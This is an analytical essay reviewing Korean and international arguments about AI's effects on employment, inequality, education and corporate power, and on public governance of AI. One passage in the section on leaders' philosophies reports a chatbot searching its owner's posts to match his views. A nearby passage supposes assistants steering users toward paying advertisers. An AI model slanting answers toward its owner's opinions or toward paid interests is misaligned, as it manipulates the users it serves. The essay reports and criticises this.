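Kim Kyung-jin, a lawyer and former member of the National Assembly, expects much more disruption than these studies have found. His best argument, in his book *Artificial Intelligence and the Reshaping of Society*, dated May 2026, is about training. New lawyers used to read thousands of contracts, and junior developers used to study their seniors' code. This work was slow, but it taught them judgment. If companies give it to AI, each saves money now, but in ten or twenty years the whole profession runs short of experts. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains can leave for a competitor.

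His Korean evidence for this is thin. The recruitment site Saramin found that entry-level developer hiring in the IT sector fell 18.9% in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. The drop is large, but it covers one quarter, and Kim gives no figure for experienced developers for comparison. He also says American "computer developer" employment fell 27.5% over two years. That figure appears to be for computer programmers, whom American statisticians count separately from the much larger group of software developers.

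Kim's forecasts are weaker still. He takes many of them from an investor's list of 30 coming changes, with probabilities from four AI models. Their average estimate was an 80% chance that professional firms would have to rewrite their hourly rates within three years. Averaging the estimates adds no information about what law firms are doing. Jo mentions American researchers who asked three leading chatbots which jobs AI was most likely to replace and got a different answer from each.

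Kim includes a survey that also casts doubt on his layoff figures. Of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59% said that citing AI as the reason for layoffs is received better by investors and other stakeholders. If so, totals based on companies' own explanations probably overstate how many layoffs AI caused.

Lee argues that companies are finding they still need people. He begins with two failed predictions. In 2013, he writes, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne declared that about half of American jobs would vanish within 10 to 20 years. Around the same time, the research firm Forrester predicted the loss of 22.7 million jobs by 2025. Lee is unfair to Frey and Osborne, who estimated how many jobs computers could technically take over, which is much closer to an exposure score than to a forecast.

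His recent cases are more persuasive. In July 2026, Ford brought back about 350 experienced engineers and technicians after AI-based quality checks had missed defects and led to recalls. The consultancy Careerminds surveyed 600 personnel managers who had cut staff because of AI in 2025, and 68.3% said their companies had rehired some of those people within six months. The survey shows that many employers cut too deeply, but not how many jobs came back, since a company that dismissed 100 people and rehired five would count towards that figure. The AI systems those companies tried are also already out of date.

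Lee also questions the timing of the fall in youth hiring. American job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked about six months before ChatGPT's release, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI started the decline, though AI could still have prolonged it.

Kim and Lee disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ford wanted its experienced people back, which is consistent with Kim's worry that companies value seniors and neglect juniors. But Lee's cases count against the wholesale replacement that Kim describes elsewhere. Park's prediction that AI will be a partner is compatible with both views. This limits its use as a guide to employment, because a program can be a partner to a senior lawyer and still replace her assistant.

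### Inequality and the safety net

The Korean wage data give some support to the concern about inequality that Park's publisher attributes to his book. The OECD found higher wage growth only in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and the gains went to men and highly skilled workers. Older forms of AI were associated with slower wage growth for the low-skilled. But the study also found faster employment growth for women with higher exposure to generative AI. It covers only full-time, permanent employees, so it leaves out temporary and part-time workers, whose jobs are often less secure.

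Park came closest to taking a position on income support in his March 2022 interview with 김, eight months before ChatGPT's release. He compared university entrance to the television drama *Squid Game*, in which players die if they lose a children's game, whichever game it is. He argued that changing the entrance exam would change the game but leave the penalty in place. In his view, Korea should first expand its safety net so that people could fail and start again. He said only three OECD countries spent less on welfare, and dismissed the idea that a country with an annual budget of about 600 trillion won couldn't afford more.

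The argument also applies to AI, because a worker whose trade is shrinking needs an income while learning another. Park didn't say how large the payments should be, who should receive them or how to fund them, so his argument remains a case for welfare in general. Retraining is a weak point in Korea. The OECD reports that 13% of Korean adults take part in adult learning, the lowest share among its members, compared with an average of 40%. Only 42% of Korean firms that have adopted AI have trained employees to work with it.

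### What schools and universities should teach

In the same interview, Park complained that Korean schools still prepared children for an industrial society, with a national curriculum, standard textbooks and a single entrance exam suited to mass production. Officials and professors revised the curriculum only every five to seven years, and teachers and students had little say. Since today's pupils would spend most of their lives doing things they had never seen at school, he thought the one essential skill was building up knowledge on their own.

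His later case for AI literacy extends this to adults. According to the publisher, Park thinks that AI affects most areas of life and that people have to understand what it is doing before they can decide how to respond. This is reasonable, but literacy is limited as an employment policy because it may help an applicant get one of the remaining junior jobs without making companies offer more of them.

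Park was more specific about who would teach the subject. In 2022, he said, Seoul, Gyeonggi and Daegu had about 70% of the informatics teachers they needed, several other regions had less than half, and North Jeolla had under 30%. The country's eight university departments of computer education produced about 200 graduates a year. He wanted at least 500 places in those departments, easier transfers into them, and a route into teaching for computer science graduates. These are his most practical proposals on education, and he made them before the rush to bring chatbots into classrooms. There is no clear record of his view of Korea's AI textbooks.

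Near the end of *AI Lecture 2025* (pages 395 and 396), Park complains that fewer than half of Korean universities have even one basic science department, and that talented doctoral students go abroad as a matter of course. The source of the first figure is unclear, and it depends heavily on what counts as a university. Korea has about 190 four-year universities and 130 two-year colleges. If 60% of the four-year universities and none of the colleges had such a department, the share would drop to about 36% when the colleges were counted.

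His broader worry about losing talent has better support. The OECD also describes a continuing brain drain from Korea that includes AI specialists, and 장지연 reports that Korea produced one notable AI model in 2024, against 40 in the United States and 15 in China. Science departments are unlikely to be the main reason for that gap, since private investment in AI was about 80 times as large in the United States as in Korea.

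Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor of computer science at the Korean science university KAIST, is more concerned with the classroom. In his 2026 lecture slides, *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* ("The arrival of the AGI era: rethinking the role of university education"), he argues that universities are losing their ability to certify what a graduate can do. Students can copy essays and code from a chatbot, and some employers now look at a portfolio of AI work instead of a degree. He proposes setting problems that have no model answer and grading how students reach their conclusions.

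In one of Kim Jin-hyung's exercises, students study why cities are hotter than the countryside. They use a chatbot to identify the causes, simulate how the heat spreads, and then use the chatbot again to summarise the results and draft a policy. Like Park, Kim puts asking the right question ahead of memorising answers. His proposal is easier to try than Park's, because a lecturer can change an assignment without waiting for the government to reform science policy.

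He may go too far in treating calculation, memory and routine procedures as skills that are losing value. Kim Kyung-jin's argument about junior lawyers suggests that people acquire judgment partly by doing routine work. An example in Kim Jin-hyung's own slides also supports this view. An older version of ChatGPT answered that 3.11 was larger than 3.9, ran a program that gave the right answer, and still repeated the wrong one. A student needs to understand decimals to catch that mistake, and some experience of building simulations to catch a similar one in the heat exercise.

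## Trust in AI companies and who should decide: from the 2024 book to public roles

Park's case against the technology leaders runs across more than a hundred pages of *AI Lecture 2025*. In the extracts and contents list published by Librairie Coréenne, it comes to roughly this:

1. A few companies control the strongest AI models.
2. They disclose little about how they build them (page 239).
3. They make safety pledges but resist binding duties (page 347).
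4. Their leaders hold contested philosophies.
5. The public therefore has to live by ideas it didn't choose and may not notice, which makes international rules urgent (page 363).

Park's phrase "unelected super-elite" echoes an open letter of March 2023, which he discusses on page 283. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others asked developers to halt large AI experiments, and said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions alone. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Critics including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter reflected longtermism, one of the philosophies Park warns about, though this doesn't make its complaint about unelected leaders wrong.

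Park treats AI companies differently from car companies, whose heads are also unelected, because he fears a monopoly on ideas as well as on technology. A carmaker's beliefs about the far future hardly affect what its drivers think, but a chatbot answers its users' questions about history, law and politics.

### Who controls the models and what they disclose

Park calls AI a natural monopoly, a market in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. If training a model costs $F$ and serving each of $n$ users costs $c$, the average cost per user is

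$$\frac{F}{n}+c$$

Park puts the cost of training ChatGPT at 3.7 trillion won. Spread over 100 million users, that is 37,000 won each, but a rival with 10 million users would need 370,000 won from each. Park's total is probably far too high for one training run, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4's cost at somewhat over $100 million. Even if the training cost is lower, the larger company still has a lower cost per user.

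Park's own chapter on open-source AI weakens this premise. A firm that downloads a model doesn't have to pay for training it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, and the best downloadable models are now some months behind the leading closed ones. A few companies control the strongest systems, but a school or small business has far more choice.

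An elected government can also overrule a company about who may use its best product. In June 2026 the United States put an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Korean users have little say in such a decision because they cannot vote in American elections.

Park also complains that OpenAI does not disclose its hardware or training methods. The company cited confidentiality, which he found strange given its founding principles. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, or trained parameters. It reported that the larger one had 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, but described the training data only in general terms. Two days later it launched its flagship, GPT-5, without giving either figure. Park's criticism is now too broad to apply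 to all of OpenAI's products, but it still applies to the strongest ones.

The EU's AI Act goes further than voluntary disclosure. Since August 2025, it has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the market to publish a summary of the training content. A summary reveals much less than the data itself would, but the requirement supports Park's case for binding rules.

### Safety pledges and binding duties

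Park's third premise comes from a fight over legislation. He writes that the companies involved called for regulation and announced their own commitments but were reluctant to accept the burden. He quotes a letter in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and others argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them. The fight was almost certainly over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

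OpenAI opposed that bill, but Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Park's premise was therefore too broad even when he wrote it, although SB 53 requires much less of companies than the earlier bill would have.

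Voluntary pledges have fared worse. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, cited that decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a constant reason to abandon the promise. A law that binds every competitor removes much of that reason. This doesn't depend on any particular philosophy, and it is the best support Park's conclusion has received since his book came out.

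The newest commitments are stronger than a pledge but still not mandatory. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This counts against Park, because companies that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to let outsiders in. But the underlying accord with the White House is voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to established standards and can lose their licences.

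### Whether a leader's philosophy reaches the product

The philosophies in Park's fourth premise, longtermism, effective altruism and effective accelerationism, have different aims. Effective accelerationism arose largely in opposition to effective altruism and its worries about AI. It is hard to see how all three could form one ideological monopoly, though Park says only that this may happen.

A leader's opinions have reached a chatbot's answers in at least one clear case. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The company explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had looked for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. It changed the model's instructions. Users could catch this because the searches were visible, but the same preference would have been much harder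 to notice if training had produced it.

Broader comparisons are harder to interpret. Maarten Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), had models describe some 4,000 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. This method does not establish the claim in the title, since training text and national law could produce the same differences without any founder's involvement.

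A better test would compare the answers a company's AI product gives before and after a change of leader, using rival products as a control. Suppose the share of answers that agree with the new leader's published views rises from 40% to 60%, while the share for rival products rises from 40% to 55%. The change of leader can then account for only about 5 of the 20 percentage points.

A philosophy could also affect what a company chooses to work on. Leaders who care most about the far future might spend more on preventing catastrophes than on reducing discrimination in hiring software. Budgets broken down by topic would help settle this, but companies don't generally publish them. The strongest evidence would be decisions that follow the philosophy and cost the company money. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is evidence against the philosophy's influence, since someone worried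 about humanity's long-term future should want to keep such a promise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Competition and money explain more of what these companies do than Park's emphasis on ideas suggests.

The American security technologist Bruce Schneier argues for distrust without relying on claims about what leaders believe. In *AI를 믿을수 있는가* ("Can we trust AI?"), an essay printed in Korean in April 2024, he separates two kinds of trust. People trust a friend because they know the friend's intentions, but they can trust a restaurant's food without knowing the cook because health laws constrain the kitchen. Because the same word covers both, people easily start treating a company as a friend, although a company can't have that kind of relationship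 with them.

Schneier expects AI to make the mistake worse, because a chatbot converses in ordinary language and an assistant that follows someone all day will learn their habits and moods. He asks whether a chatbot would recommend a particular airline because it is cheapest or because the airline paid the AI company. False answers are a separate reason for distrust, but a chatbot could steer its user this way without giving any. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers, but users have no practical way to check this.

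Schneier proposes laws on transparency and safety with penalties heavy enough to change behaviour, publicly built AI models, and a fiduciary duty for companies that run personal assistants, like a lawyer's obligation to act in a client's best interests. His diagnosis is the stronger one, because replacing an accelerationist chief executive with a more cautious one would leave the company's incentives unchanged. Park also asks how a country should decide its rules, a question Schneier's essay mostly leaves open.

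### Public questions before policy

Park proposes using a green paper to address these questions, following Germany's example. His book has a section on Germany's green and white papers, and he most likely means *Work 4.0*, the labour ministry's project on how digital technology would change employment. The ministry published a green paper of questions in April 2015 and a white paper of proposals in November 2016. The 19 months between them fit the "about two years" of debate with unions and civic groups that Park described in his 2022 interview.

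In between, the ministry took written submissions from unions, employers and other associations, commissioned research and held public events, including a touring film festival. In 2019 Germany widened public support for retraining workers whose jobs technology might replace, in line with the white paper. But a proposed personal account, which would have given people starting credit to spend on training or time away from work, did not become law.

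The method's main weakness for AI is that it is slow. A debate of the same length that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have ended in June 2024, by which time OpenAI had replaced the original model twice. The delay is a problem for a rule about model size, which can be out of date in a year. It matters less for questions that stay much the same as the technology changes, such as who should pay when a chatbot's advice injures someone.

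Park got a chance to apply the method in 2025. On 7 February the Institute for Democracy, the Democratic Party's think tank, launched "Questions for All Q" through its Collective Intelligence Center, which Park headed. Any citizen could post a question on the project's website. First-term members of parliament would reply or pass the main points to the relevant committees, and the discussion would go into a green paper. The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Drives Early Presidential Election... Launches 'Presidential Pledge Committee'* reported that the project was also expected, in effect, to draft the party's election promises.

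These two jobs are hard to combine, because a green paper should leave the answers open and a party needs them before an election. South Korea voted on 3 June 2025, less than four months after the launch.

The project's first dialogue, a video released in March, shows the difficulty. Park moderated a discussion of AI between the party leader, Lee Jae-myung, and two experts, Ha Jung-woo and Oh Hye-yeon of KAIST. Lee already had answers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges..."*, he wanted every citizen to have free use of generative AI, and suggested that if Korea produced a company like Nvidia and the people owned 30% of it, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. Park brought up the "solar pension", which pays local residents part of a solar farm's earnings, but it is unclear whether he wanted to share AI profits the same way.

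Lee's idea is less generous than it sounds. Nvidia made a profit of about 100 trillion won in its 2025 financial year. If it had paid out all of it, a 30% stake would have brought in 30 trillion won, or about 580,000 won for each South Korean. The total is less than 5% of the government's annual budget, and getting it would depend on Korea producing one of the most profitable companies in the world.

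A local experiment came closer to Park's method. In March 2025 Gwangsan, a district of Gwangju, published a green paper on sustainable jobs, with 20 key questions drawn from those of 1,436 citizens. In April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Yongwoo, National Assembly Member*, its mayor gave the paper to Lee Yong-woo, the member of parliament who handled labour for Questions for All Q, and Lee promised to support the experiment under the next government. Each published question represented about 72 people on average, so whoever merges the questions has a good deal of influence, and a green paper should explain how they were merged.

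Lee Jae-myung won the presidency, but there is no clear record that a national green paper was finished. Two weeks after the election, his transition team opened its own website, Modueui Gwangjang ("Everyone's Square"), which had collected 2,336 policy proposals by about a week later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Policy Proposals to Debates*. The site kept the idea of open participation, but a proposal already contains an answer. For example, a proposal to give schools free chatbots skips the question of whether schools need them.

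### AI as national strategy

In September 2025 the government set up the National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* reported that it had 33 private-sector members and eight subcommittees. There is no clear record of Park holding a post on the committee, so it is impossible to say whether holding office changed his message.

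The committee worked in nearly the reverse order of a green paper. At its launch on 8 September, it presented 12 strategic fields and the goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its members then held about 100 meetings and a two-day debate, and had a draft by November, according to the government's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026). The committee confirmed the plan on 25 February 2026 after receiving 559 opinions from the public, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee releases 8 months of results*.

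Gwangsan had heard from more than twice as many people about jobs in a single district. Writing an opinion on a long government plan takes more effort than asking a question, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the committee finished in under six months, and the public had little chance to debate whether being in the top three was the right goal.

Ha Jung-woo has been central to this strategy. He led AI research at the internet company Naver until June 2025, when Lee made him the first presidential secretary for AI. According to Ahn (2025) in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*, Lee also chose the head of LG's AI laboratory, Bae Kyung-hoon, as science minister. On 31 August 2026 Ha became the committee's vice-chair. In his inaugural speech, covered by 안 (2026) in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*, he promised large projects in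 semiconductors, robotics and data centres, and "AI for everyone". He said the gains should not go only to a few companies or a particular class.

Ha shares Park's worry about depending on a handful of foreign companies, but his remedy is for Korea to build its own models. The Korea Times reported that he warned American export controls could return at any time and called for a review of whether the state-backed project to build domestic models could still narrow the gap with the leaders. His argument about supply is persuasive because a hospital that relies on a foreign model needs an alternative if Washington cuts off access.

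A domestic model wouldn't by itself resolve Park's complaint about who decides, since it could move decisions from executives in California to executives at Naver or LG. The public would gain more control only if the state attached conditions to its funding, such as publishing the training data or letting independent researchers test the model. Ha and Bae serve an elected president, but Korean presidents can't stand for a second term, so voters who object can only vote against his party.

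### AI policy as a matter of rights

The digital-rights campaigner Chang Yeo-kyung treats AI policy as a matter of citizens' rights. If a company's software rejects a job applicant, a right gives her a claim against that company now, even if most people are happy with the software, while a green paper gives her one voice among thousands in shaping a future law. Since March 2024, Korean privacy law has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in serious cases, refuse it. This protection is weaker than it looks, because a decision is no longer fully automated if a manager reviews the software's score before rejecting an applicant.

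Public debate is needed to decide which rights people should have, and rights are needed because a majority may overlook the people an AI system harms most. Political independence also matters. In October 2026, civic groups launched the AI Citizens' Forum in Seoul to monitor the concentration of wealth and power around AI and to propose policies, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI시민포럼 공식 출범* (2026). Its aims are close to Park's, but as a civil-society body it can criticise the government's AI plans more freely than a project run by the governing party's think tank.
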